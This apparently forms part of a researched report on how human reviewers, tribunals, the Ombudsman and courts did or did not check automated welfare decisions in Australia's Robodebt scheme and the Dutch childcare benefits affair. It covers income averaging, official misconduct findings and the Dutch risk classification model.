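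The two best-known frontline witnesses both described this period. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process could not bring together everything an officer needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016, she raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk, then with her director and assistant director. She wrote that staff were being asked to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and so to commit "a fraudulent act", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

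Taylor's message is strong evidence because she wrote it at the time, to people who could have corrected her if she had misunderstood her instructions. It also implies that officers could sometimes see that a debt was wrong. In those cases, Taylor lacked permission to act on what she saw.

The second witness, who used the pseudonym "Craig Simpson", worked as a compliance officer from May to December 2015. He told the commission that he and his colleagues soon noticed "clear and obvious examples" of incomes based on invalid assumptions. Managers replied that staff were not responsible for the policy, only for carrying it out. He said staff who raised concerns were "in essence told to shut up".

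These officers were case reviewers, and by their own accounts they could recognise at least the more obvious errors. Two witnesses cannot establish what every office was like. But the commission's finding about the growth of averaging does not depend on their evidence, and it shows that having a person on each case did not prevent the central error, because that person's job was to apply the rule that produced it.

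### The online system, 2016 to 2017

The Online Compliance Intervention went live for a limited group on 11 July 2016, and Human Services rolled it out fully in September. The system notified a recipient of a discrepancy and directed them to a website to explain it. It averaged the employer's figure if the recipient did not reply or did not explain the discrepancy.

The system also averaged a recipient's income if they agreed with the yearly total, which affected people who were trying to help. They confirmed the total because it was correct, and the website did not warn them that the system would then average it, often over the whole year.

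The department intended most cases to involve no officer, because the savings depended on it. Its staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online, and managers told officers to send people back to the website. Officers who did deal with a case had to use faulty software, which sometimes deleted income that a person had already declared, or counted the same job twice because it had failed to match two versions of an employer's name. Holmes wrote that compliance officers, as well as recipients, struggled with the system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so angry callers could not point to the step that had gone wrong.

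It is harder to establish what officers were allowed to correct. In January 2017, a long-serving Centrelink worker told a journalist that staff were "not allowed to check" the system's results against evidence that the person or their employer had already supplied. The worker listed five causes of incorrect debts, including directions that kept compliance officers from correcting errors. In a media statement, the department dismissed the claims as "incorrect".

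Human Services then introduced a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the staff's concerns were valid. The check suggests that there were errors to catch, but it is weaker support for the claim that officers could not look at earlier evidence, since the department might have added the check for other reasons. Taylor's message supports that claim better, because she had described much the same instruction a year earlier, under the manual programme.

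The department's head, Kathryn Campbell, responded to the January claims by emailing staff on 25 January to assure them that the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts. The commission found this to be false. Taylor, who received the email according to The Canberra Times, wrote to Campbell the same day. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with what Taylor and the whistle-blower had said. The newspaper also reported that Taylor was one of several public servants who told the commission that nobody had taken their concerns seriously.

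### Twenty thousand letters a week

In September 2016, Human Services went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notifications a week. These were almost certainly the first letters that opened a review, rather than debt notices. The department's data support this reading. By 27 January 2017, the system had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of the roughly 131,000 who had gone through it. At 20,000 a week, the department would have written to that many people in less than seven weeks, yet the full system had been running for about four months. Either the department did not keep up the peak rate or the total leaves out people whose reviews were unfinished.

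Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year under the old process. At its peak, the new one opened that many cases in a week. This comparison overstates the change in one respect, because an officer worked on an old review from start to finish, while a new one might involve only a letter. Counting people instead of letters is fairer, and in its first half-year the online system raised averaged debts against nearly five times as many people as officers had previously investigated in a full year.

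The department had promised the government 866,857 reviews for the financial years from 2010 to 2013 alone. These would have taken 43 years at the old pace, but only 43 weeks at 20,000 a week. The department therefore could not have investigated each case individually without hiring far more staff, which would have used up much of the money it hoped to save.

Human Services also said that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 led to a debt after review. Critics called the other 20 per cent an error rate. The 80 per cent figure does not show how often the system was right, although both sides treated it that way. A person who never saw the letter could end up with a debt by default, so the high rate of debts might simply reflect how many people did not reply.

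### More staff, 2017 to 2019

Tenille Collins, a director at Human Services, testified that in December 2016 she "switched off" automatic debt-raising for people who had not responded to their letters. She said she did this because of press criticism and her own misgivings. Collins said that Malisa Golightly, a deputy secretary of the department, was furious when she found out and screamed at her for about an hour. She also said that Golightly had threatened her job several times.

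A director could thus halt averaging for everyone who had not replied, which no compliance officer could have done from a single file. Collins recalled that the system went back to averaging some months later. The commission gave slightly different dates. It found that there was a suspension from February to August 2017 for people who had received a first letter but had not started or finished their review. Her switch and this suspension may have been separate steps.

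In February 2017, the department gave the online programme a new name, Employment Income Confirmation. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, had ordered several changes, including a manual step before the system calculated an averaged debt. Because the website had failed, the department later brought in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries. The last version, Check and Update Past Income, ran until the scheme ended.

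None of this changed the calculation, and after the suspension the department could still treat an averaged figure as proof. The commission accepted that Tudge wanted, in part, to make the system work better, but found that he was not open to any significant change in its fundamental features. A manual step before averaging might have caught a duplicated employer or a missing declaration, and it probably spared some people a false debt, though Holmes's overview gives no number. Even an officer who completed the step perfectly would have passed on an averaged figure, which was unreliable for anyone whose pay varied.

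Human Services stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the government's senior legal adviser told it that averaged income could not prove a debt. It stopped because of that legal advice, not because staff reviewing cases had gained the power to set the method aside.

### Targets, training and automatic recovery

Simpson said managers ranked compliance officers on a spreadsheet that recorded how many calls they made and how many debts they raised. He called it "a total obsession with getting numbers". Staff did not know what the targets were, only whether they were meeting them. If his account is right, an officer who spent an afternoon establishing that someone owed nothing would have ranked lower as a result.

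The commission also had evidence of the pressure from sources other than Simpson. It found from the department's papers that the people running the scheme measured success by the number of completed reviews and the savings. This makes a ranking of this kind plausible, but it does not show how many offices had one.

He also said that officers had no training in the human side of the scheme, although many of the people they dealt with were in great distress. He saw signs of dishonesty in only a handful of cases. Most people had made honest mistakes in a complicated reporting system, he said, but managers expected officers to treat everyone alike.

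Other staff described similar conditions in anonymous written submissions, quoted at length in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023). One former employee said that managers had told staff to "shut up and just do our job", almost the words Simpson used. Another claimed that the department had dismissed them for speaking out. A third said that they were burnt out and had stopped questioning decisions they knew to be wrong. These accounts are weaker evidence than testimony, since nobody cross-examined the writers and people with grievances are more likely to write in. Their resemblance to Simpson's evidence gives them some support, although his evidence had been in the news for months by the time the submissions appeared.

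One submission, however, gives an eyewitness account of the department cancelling a debt of about A$10,000 within an hour, while the recipient was on the telephone saying that she would kill herself. If the account is accurate, someone in the department could cancel a debt quickly, and the obstacle in ordinary cases would have been the rules about when to use that power rather than the software.

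Once a debt existed, much of the recovery ran without staff. If a person still receiving benefits did not agree to a repayment plan within 28 days, the system began withholding part of their payments. The department could order the tax office or a bank to hand over a former recipient's money, and it generated the vast majority of these orders automatically. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector.

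It is less clear whether an officer who doubted a debt could have stopped this process. Holmes recommended that staff generally refrain from recovering a debt while the person is disputing it, which suggests that the department had not reliably done so. But the recommendation does not establish that officers had tried to halt recovery and failed.

### Documents and memories

Taylor's message, the 2014 comparison of averaged and manual debts and the pilot results all date from before the public outcry, so nobody wrote them with an inquiry in mind. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Hearing Block 4* (2023) records that the commission also had an expert review with maps of each stage of the three later versions. With this evidence, we can say with confidence what the rules were and what senior staff had been told.

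Everyday practice is harder to establish because Simpson gave evidence more than seven years after he had left, and nobody could check his memory of conversations with managers against a recording. The list of exhibits in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Day 41 − Hearing Block 4, 3 March 2023* (2023) includes a signed statement and his employment history, so the commission knew who he was and where he had worked, even though he used a pseudonym.

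Collins had reason to present her own part favourably, and her account of Golightly's reaction went unanswered because Golightly had died in 2021. The same list includes a letter correcting Collins's written statement, dated two days before she testified. It also includes three emails headed "OCI automatic assessment processing" (OCI stands for Online Compliance Intervention). There is therefore probably a written record of her decision to switch off the averaging, though the shouting would not have left one.

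The evidence from senior officials has wider gaps. When the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014, nobody took minutes. A draft briefing on the pilot never went to Campbell, and the commission could not tell whether she had heard the results in person or whether her staff had been afraid to give her bad news. The commission rejected several officials' evidence outright. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* explains that it quotes emails and briefs at length because direct evidence was "so lacking". The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but its task was not to re-examine the whole scheme.

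These gaps matter more for deciding who deceived whom than for judging what officers could do. No one's memory is needed to establish the instructions to send people back to the website, or the rule that income was averaged when people did not reply. Claims about intimidation and rankings do rely on memory, so they are credible mainly where documents or independent witnesses support them.

### The department's defence

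Human Services argued that averaging was a "last resort". Recipients could enter their real fortnightly earnings, and the system averaged only if they did not. On this view, an officer's check was unnecessary because the person who knew the facts best could correct the record. The department later told the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, that averaged income was the best available evidence.

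This argument has some merit. Recipients often know when they worked, and some corrected the figures. Irregular pay made it difficult to declare income accurately, so some discrepancies reflected real overpayments. A welfare agency cannot ignore a mismatch just because the recipient does not reply.

The pilot had already shown that most people would not respond. Some had moved since they last claimed, and the letters went to old addresses or to online accounts they no longer checked. Others needed payslips from up to five years before, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed. Averaging was supposed to be a last resort, but 76 per cent of people in the online system received an averaged debt.

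Recipients who remembered their earnings but had no paperwork were also in a poor position. At a hearing in February 2023, Holmes said a person's own assurance that they had declared their income correctly would not have stood "an ice cube's chance in hell" against the online program (InDaily, *Robodebt victims had ‘ice cube’s chance in hell’ with Centrelink*, 2023). This was the commissioner's view, not testimony. The witness she was questioning said only that he assumed she was right and that he had not worked in the relevant department.

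The defence fails mainly because Human Services had the legal power to ask employers for pay records and had used it for years. Averaged income was the best available evidence only because the department had largely stopped looking for better. If Taylor and the whistle-blower were right, the department sometimes held better evidence in its own files and told officers to disregard it. Failing to reply is also not evidence of what someone earned in a given fortnight, however many chances they had to respond.

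For automated decisions, the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a clear route for people to seek review, plain-language explanations of how the decisions work, publication of the business rules so that independent experts can examine them, and a body with power to audit the systems. These recommendations do not include putting an officer back on every case. Holmes separately recommends that managers consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback. Publishing the rules would have helped more than adding reviewers, because anyone who knew how averaging worked could have seen the flaw. Taylor saw it, but her managers did not have to show her objection to anyone outside the department.

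## Robodebt's later checks: review officers, tribunals and the Ombudsman

People who disputed a Robodebt could take it to reviewers who had played no part in raising it, first inside the department and then outside. Most reviewers decided one case at a time. The worker in the earlier example owed nothing but received a debt of A$5,850. A reviewer who saw the payslips could cancel that debt, but the department would still accept averaged income as proof, so the next person with the same pattern of work would still receive one. Stopping those debts meant overturning that rule, and few reviewers had the power to do it.

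| Reviewer | Power over one debt | Power over the rule | Decisions public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised review officer | Could change or cancel it | None | No |
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal, first tier | Could change or cancel it | None | No |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Could recommend a change | Could recommend a change | Yes, in published reports |
| Federal Court | Could declare it unlawful | Could reject the reasoning behind it | Yes |

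### Review inside the department

Authorised review officers are staff who reconsider a decision when the person affected asks. Bannister reports in *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* that Luke Baker, a review officer from 2014 to 2017, told the royal commission there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose. The debt team had previously sent review officers an explanation of each debt, but under Robodebt this was missing. Baker also said that staff received no training in reviewing decisions made by averaging.

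By Baker's account, the review officers had authority over the individual debt but lacked information and, to some extent, skill. An officer who cannot see how a colleague reached a figure must either recalculate it from scratch or trust it. This is only one person's recollection, and it does not show how many debts review officers cancelled, but it fits the evidence that the debt notices did not explain the calculation either.

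Baker and his colleagues also objected to the method itself. He said senior staff told them each time that the system was "working as intended". A customer service worker who testified as "Ms Smith" said that after she raised concerns, the department formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving people with debt problems.

### What the tribunal decided

Someone unhappy with the internal review could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could look at the facts and the law afresh and replace the department's decision with its own. Lawyers call this merits review. Social security cases started in the tribunal's first tier and could be appealed to the second. The Administrative Review Council's *Social Security Issues Paper* lists both stages.

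On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat in the tribunal's first tier, ruled that averaging was unlawful because it did not provide enough evidence to calculate a debt. Other first-tier decisions in 2016 and 2017 also set aside debts that involved averaging. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, later told parliament that the royal commission had counted 424 tribunal cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and referred to five decisions by Carney.

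Unlike Baker, these reviewers could demand a justification for the debt and knew what the law required. Their review was more than nominal for the person who appealed, because it changed the outcome. But a tribunal's view of the law does not bind a department in other cases, as a court's does. The royal commission, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, said Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" and kept averaging.

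The tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, so a recipient with an identical debt had no easy way to learn that someone else had won. An appeal to the second tier by either department would have made the cases public, but neither appealed.

The reasons for not appealing are only partly clear. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews and appeals at Human Services, had a list of the tribunal cases, which by May 2017 recorded that there were no grounds for appealing against the March ruling. She accepted at the royal commission that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct, according to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the commission's report. But *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reported that she had never read the ruling. The royal commission found that the lack of appeals shielded Social Services from bad publicity.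 This finding concerns the effect of not appealing, so it is weaker evidence of the motive.

Whatever the motive, the arrangement favoured the department. A recipient who won had no reason to appeal, and the department could keep using the rule as long as it did not appeal its losses. Robodebt produced 794,000 false debts. The 424 tribunal cases amounted to about one for every 1,900 of these, so the department gave up little by losing them. The Federal Court later held, in a judgment quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, that the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal rulings or by appealing to a court that could settle the question.

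Senior staff heard about the rulings. Bundy sent her list to Annette Musolino, the department's chief lawyer. In early 2018 Musolino told the department's new head, Renée Leon, about another of Carney's decisions. Leon asked, "Did we make an error?" Musolino replied that the department had not, because it had relied on the information available at the time. The royal commission found that Musolino had no reasonable basis for the assurances she gave Leon about averaging.

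### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can open an inquiry without waiting for a complaint, and did so in January 2017 after weeks of bad press about Robodebt. Unlike the tribunal, the Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme, including whether it was lawful.

Social Services' lawyers had already addressed that question in 2014, when they advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. On 16 January 2017, officials from the department, including the deputy secretary Serena Wilson and Catherine Halbert, met the Ombudsman's staff and did not mention the advice. Two days later, the department asked one of the same lawyers for a new opinion, and she wrote that it could use averaging as a last resort. The royal commission found that the new opinion was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced her.

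In February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. Staff drafted a reply with both opinions attached, but the royal commission concluded that Wilson decided to leave out the 2014 opinion. Human Services had meanwhile given the Ombudsman a 2015 briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, which referred to a need for new legislation, and the office asked Social Services about this.

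On 1 March, Social Services sent the Ombudsman a document that combined the two opinions. It falsely stated that Human Services had changed the proposal after the first opinion, from 2014, which gave the Ombudsman a reason to disregard that opinion's warning. According to the royal commission's findings, reproduced in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), officials also withheld the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the first opinion was about the same scheme.

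Human Services was not open with the Ombudsman either. Musolino took no steps to provide two pieces of internal legal advice that the Ombudsman had asked for. The royal commission also found that the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, had stopped work on advice about whether averaging was lawful because she was concerned about what the Ombudsman might discover.

The Ombudsman published a report in April 2017 that criticised the department's planning, risk management and poor communication with recipients and staff. On the scheme's legality, he relied heavily on a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services, which was included as an appendix. Pratt wrote that the scheme was operating in line with the legislation, but he had not checked whether this was true.

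But the deception only partly explains the outcome. The Ombudsman's office had drafted a passage about legality and left it out. The royal commission found that the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, had taken none of the steps available to have the question of legality resolved, and that he could have published the draft passage anyway. It concluded that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

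The harm came from how officials and ministers used the report. Both departments cited it, including Pratt's assurance, as evidence that the scheme was lawful. Officials told Michael Keenan, who became minister for human services in December 2017, that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's ability to calculate debts accurately. The royal commission found that the report did not support this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission writes that the Ombudsman "determined" that the scheme complied with the law, but the royal commission criticised him for avoiding the question.

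Most of the scheme's online reviews took place after these early warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) records about 220,000 under the first online version and 929,000, or about four in five of the total, under the two that followed from early 2017.

In 2019 the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, checked whether Human Services had carried out his office's earlier recommendations. This time the draft report included a section on legality. Manthorpe removed it after Leon told him that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that his comments might influence a court case. On 27 March, before the report came out, government lawyers advised Leon's department that the woman bringing that case had good prospects, but Leon did not correct what she had told Manthorpe.

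### The case that ended averaging

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton asked the Federal Court to rule on her debt. Five days after she filed, Human Services recalculated it. The royal commission found that the government was trying to avoid a ruling on income averaging. If a recipient accepted a corrected debt and dropped the case, the government could keep using averaging, as it had after each tribunal defeat.

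Deanna Amato brought a second case on 6 June, and the government tried to avoid a ruling in hers as well. But the lawyers who had assessed Masterton's case had also recommended seeking a more senior opinion on averaging, and the department took five months to prepare that request. On 24 September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt. In October another lawyer advised that the government had no "properly arguable defence" to Amato's claim.

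The minister, Stuart Robert, learned of the Solicitor-General's opinion on 29 October and announced the end of debts based solely on averaging on 19 November. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the court made orders in Amato's case. In them, it described the decision to raise her debt as legally irrational because the department had no evidence that could support it. Carney had made substantially the same ruling 32 months earlier.

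The government announced the end of the scheme before the Federal Court made its orders, so it oversimplified when it said in its 2023 response that the scheme ended because the court found it unlawful. The two cases mattered before the orders because they forced the government to consider whether it could defend averaging in front of a judge. The tribunal had never put it in that position. A public defeat in court would have given everyone with an averaged debt an argument to use against the government.

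### Who misled whom

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation because the commissioner had a conflict of interest. She found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

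Kilgour cleared Morrison, Campbell, Musolino and Halbert because she concluded that their conduct did not meet the legal definition of corruption. Even a serious failure in an official's job does not necessarily meet that definition. She did not accept that Morrison "should have realised" the cabinet proposal was misleading, so his failure to notice was not a breach of honesty or good faith. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly objects to the decision, quotes this passage and reports that she thought he could rely on his officials' advice.

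The royal commission had judged Morrison more harshly. He had read in the 2015 briefing that the scheme needed new legislation, and the commission thought he should have asked why the later proposal said it did not. The two inquiries' findings on him are compatible if he was careless but honest. Their findings on Halbert are harder to reconcile, because the royal commission found that she had deliberately helped to mislead the Ombudsman. Clearing her of corruption does not mean that the Ombudsman received everything he had asked for.

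The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Some of the most important evidence came from admissions made during its own investigation, which were inadmissible in a criminal court. The commission could therefore base its findings on more evidence than a prosecutor could have used, though the findings required a lower standard of proof than a conviction.

Both corruption findings concern someone who misled the people checking the scheme. They strengthen the case that the reviewers failed partly because they lacked information, and that officials deliberately kept it from them. But the withholding of the 2014 advice doesn't fully explain the failure, because Carney could see from a single case that the department lacked evidence for the debt, and the Ombudsman's office had enough doubts to draft a passage about them. Carney had no authority over other people's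 debts, but Glenn could have made his office's doubts public and did not.

### Compensation and reform

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Carney (2026) reports in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that 526,000 people were affected and that A$1.751 billion was to be repaid or written off. A further settlement in 2025 cost A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation. He gives a total of A$2.4 billion, which presumably includes the first settlement, since the A$1.751 billion and A$548.5 million add up to A$2.3 billion.

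The government has replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal and brought back the Administrative Review Council, which advises on how administrative review should work. According to the anti-corruption commission, the government has also carried out the royal commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman, including a legal duty on officials to use their best endeavours to help him.

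The Robodebt Royal Commission also wanted Services Australia to tell senior officials about important first-tier rulings, and the new tribunal to publish them. Publication is more promising, because the department's chief lawyer already had a list of the rulings in 2017 and averaging continued. If the tribunal had published them, welfare lawyers and journalists could have used them too.

Carney argues that the reforms have restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but do too little about harm built into a whole system. He asks how people would discover that a flawed automated system had made a decision about them, and how one person's successful appeal would change the system. He wants regulators who look for such flaws without waiting for someone to appeal. He is not a neutral observer, since he was the tribunal member whose rulings the department ignored, but the history of those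 rulings supports his argument.

Australia's planned law on automated decisions was meant to address some of these problems. In November 2023 the government accepted the royal commission's proposals for a consistent legal framework and a body to audit automated systems, though it promised only to consider creating an audit body or expanding an existing one. A year later, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) listed both as "ongoing". In March 2026, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), the member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for legislation with mandatory rules on transparency, safeguards and oversight.

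## Parliamentary, regulatory and leaked records: the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare, from a third of the cost for high-income families to 96 per cent for some low-income families. Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits department, pays it in advance based on information from the parents and calculates the final amount after the year ends. Parents must then repay anything they should not have received, and poorer families risk the largest debts because they get the largest advances.

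A system that pays first and checks later is open to abuse, and from 2011 politicians pushed Toeslagen to concentrate on fraud. The pressure grew in 2013 because of the so-called Bulgarian fraud. A gang had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. That year Toeslagen began using the risk classification model, which picked out individual applications, and joined a new team that investigated suspected fraud rings. Officials had very different roles in the model's process and the team's investigations, though accounts of the affair often merge the two.

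### How the model chose an application

Toeslagen ran the model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit, and formally abandoned it in July 2020. The most independent description is in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published that same month. The authority's investigators visited Toeslagen twice, questioned staff, inspected the computer systems and obtained eight of the model's scorecards, which list the indicators and the points for each.

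Suppose a single mother on a low income moved to the Netherlands two years ago and now applies for childcare benefit. Toeslagen's main computer system calculates her benefit and prepares a draft decision. Before the monthly payment, the model compares her application with thousands of earlier ones that staff had found to be correct or incorrect. It uses several dozen indicators, such as how far she lives from the childcare, her income, any benefit debts and whether she has a partner. The more clearly an indicator separated the incorrect applications from the correct ones, the more it counts towards her score, which runs from 0 to 1.

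The average score was 0.05, and more than 90 per cent of applications scored below 0.2, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter explaining the model to parliament. Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring applications to an official and paid the rest automatically.

The model was self-learning in the sense that Toeslagen regularly retrained it on new examples, including applications that officials had reviewed because of their scores. Officials' mistakes could therefore affect later scores. If an official wrongly cut a benefit because a colleague had mislaid the parent's papers, the model might have been retrained on that case as an example of an incorrect application. The ministry does not report how often this happened. Toeslagen also had staff review some applications chosen at random, which would have limited the distortion.

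One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The ministry says Toeslagen included it partly because of the Bulgarian fraud and partly because staff had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The deputy ombudsman questioned it in 2013, and concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could have a discriminatory effect. Toeslagen removed the indicator from the childcare model only in October 2018, when it no longer helped to predict errors.

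According to the scorecards, the model did not penalise dual nationality, although news reports have often said it did. A person with Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch. The model did use the age of a person's citizen service number, which Toeslagen's documentation describes as a way to determine how long someone had been in the country. The model also used income. NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* reports that the tax authority admitted giving low incomes a higher risk score since at least March 2016.

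The ministry's *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which it sent to parliament in April 2022, compares the childcare applicants whom officials reviewed with everyone who received the benefit. The figures cover 2015 to 2019.

| Characteristic | Selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Has Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Average annual income of the applicant | €14,948 | €38,485 |
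| Average monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

These differences do not prove that the model predicted errors badly. The ministry partly explains them by noting that poor single parents claim for more hours and receive more money, so errors in their applications cost more, but it concedes that it cannot rule out bias. The data protection authority objected on grounds that do not depend on the model's accuracy. It found that Toeslagen did not need the nationality indicator and had no objective justification for treating people differently because of it, so using it was unlawful and discriminatory.

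The records differ on how many applications went to officials. The data protection authority gives 100 a month, but it also reports Toeslagen's statement that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8 and then the highest-scoring of the rest. The ministry says the number depended on how many staff were available. Its later count, in *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, is 26,054 reviews of childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019, or about 367 a month. This is probably the better figure for the whole period, because it comes from the records of completed work. The figure of 100 may describe practice at one time.

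### What the official knew and could decide

The mother's application now waits for an official. This official is a case reviewer in the full sense, because Toeslagen will not pay a new claim until the official has dealt with it. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official did not know the reasons for a high score, and the tax authority confirmed this in writing. The ministry adds that officials did not know the score either.

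The official could see the application and the mother's details, including her nationality. The official had to check whether she met the legal requirements, either from the file alone or by telephoning her, inviting her to an office or sending a letter asking for documents such as contracts and proof of payment. The official could then approve, raise, lower or stop the benefit. The model's output included no proposed amount and no finding about her entitlement.

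Hiding the score has some merit, because an official who has not seen it is less prone to automation bias. But officials presumably knew that they were not looking at ordinary applications. The ministry found the reviews in Toeslagen's system under the heading "high risk", though it is unclear whether officials saw that heading. Experiments can test how such a signal affects a reviewer, and researchers have carried out some with Dutch civil servants.

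Hiding the reasons did clearer harm, because the official could not tell whether the model was responding to a likely mistake, such as an implausible distance, or merely to the mother being poor, single and foreign. An official who found nothing wrong could not say which indicator had caused the model's error. The ministry later acknowledged that data specialists and reviewers needed a proper way to exchange such information.

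The model's missing reasons explain only some of the parents' complaints. Amnesty says parents who asked which information was wrong or which document was missing often received no answer. But an official who had checked an application against the law knew which requirement the parent had failed to meet, whatever the model had done, so Toeslagen could have told parents and chose not to.

Officials were probably under less time pressure than Robodebt's staff would have been if they had checked every case, because Toeslagen matched the number of reviews to its capacity, but their incentives were worse. According to Amnesty International, which cites the parliamentary committee of 2020, the tax authority had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself by recovering enough money from alleged fraudsters. This is good evidence of pressure on the organisation, but it does not show what an individual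 official stood to gain or lose by approving an application.

### How the reviews ended

Officials stopped the benefit in 39 per cent of the 26,054 reviews, lowered it in 24 per cent, left it unchanged in 30 per cent and raised it in 7 per cent. So in more than a third of cases the parent lost no money, apart from the effects of any delay. It is hard to call this nominal review, because officials had the power to clear parents the model had selected and used it thousands of times.

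The delay could itself do harm, because a new applicant might wait several months for the first payment. Amnesty writes that selection led to the immediate suspension of benefits, but the ministry says that people who already received the benefit kept the old amount during the review and waited only for the increase they had asked for.

The figures also do not show that officials decided correctly. More than half of the 16,336 cuts exceeded €5,000. The ministry admits that Toeslagen wrongly reduced benefits when parents did not send documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. In 7,946 cases a parent was asked for evidence and sent none. Officials sent only 4,407 reminders, so at least 3,539 of those parents never received one. As in Robodebt, failing to reply could count against someone who was fully entitled to the money.

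The final settlements are another hint that some cuts were too severe. They came on average 530 days after the review, and the average award was €1,021 higher than the amount the official had left in place. In at least 2,959 of the 10,181 cases where an official stopped the benefit, the family still received something for that year. Some of these families may have won their money back, but others may have kept payments for the months before the benefit stopped or reported a change in income, so this is not a count of officials' errors.

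Few parents challenged the outcome. The *Data-analyse* records 1,619 formal objections, at most one for every ten cuts, and 206 court appeals. Some parents no doubt accepted a justified correction, but others may not have known what to dispute.

A later comparison of case files found no indication that officials treated applications selected by the model more harshly than those that reached them in other ways. This is evidence against the idea that selection by the model biased their decisions. But they may still have treated all applications too harshly, which is likely given the rules they applied.

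### The all-or-nothing rule

Suppose the official finds that the mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers 90 per cent, or €10,800, and she must pay the remaining €1,200 herself. She can prove payment of only €900. A proportionate rule would base her benefit on the €11,700 that the childcare provider received. She would be entitled to €10,530 and would have to repay €270.

Toeslagen instead treated a parent who missed any condition as having no right to the benefit, so the mother would owe the entire €10,800, forty times as much. The figures in this example are invented, but Amnesty International reports that a missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share, was enough for Toeslagen to reclaim everything and stop future payments.

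The rule turned a correct observation into an unjust result. An official who noticed the missing €300 had the information and skill to find a real discrepancy, and might have thought the consequence absurd. But as Toeslagen understood the law, the official could only ignore the discrepancy or ruin the family. Seeing the model's score and reasons would not have changed this, and more time would have helped only where it let the mother find a lost receipt.

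Parents could object to Toeslagen and then go to court. The highest court for such cases is the Council of State. According to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the second parliamentary committee found that the Council kept approving the all-or-nothing approach even after its disastrous consequences were known. A lower judge who thought a debt unfair therefore had to depart from the Council's interpretation, and could expect Toeslagen to win on appeal.

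The Council itself had more freedom to interpret the law. In October 2019 it changed its position and accepted that Toeslagen could reduce a benefit in proportion to the costs a parent had failed to pay. Parliament had not amended the law in the meantime, so the judges could probably have adopted this reading earlier. The Council apologised to parents in 2021.

In Australia, a tribunal member rejected income averaging early on but could not stop the department from using it. The Dutch judges had the authority to end the rule for everyone, but they upheld it for years. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) partly attributes the start and length of the affair to weak control by parliament and the courts.

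### Group investigations

In 2013 Toeslagen joined the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), a team that brought together several parts of the tax authority. It targeted "facilitators", people who organised benefit fraud by others, and in practice it mostly investigated childcare organisations. An investigation began with a tip from the police, a local health service or another tax office. The tip might concern a childminder who looked after too many children, incomplete contracts, or several people logging in from the same internet address.

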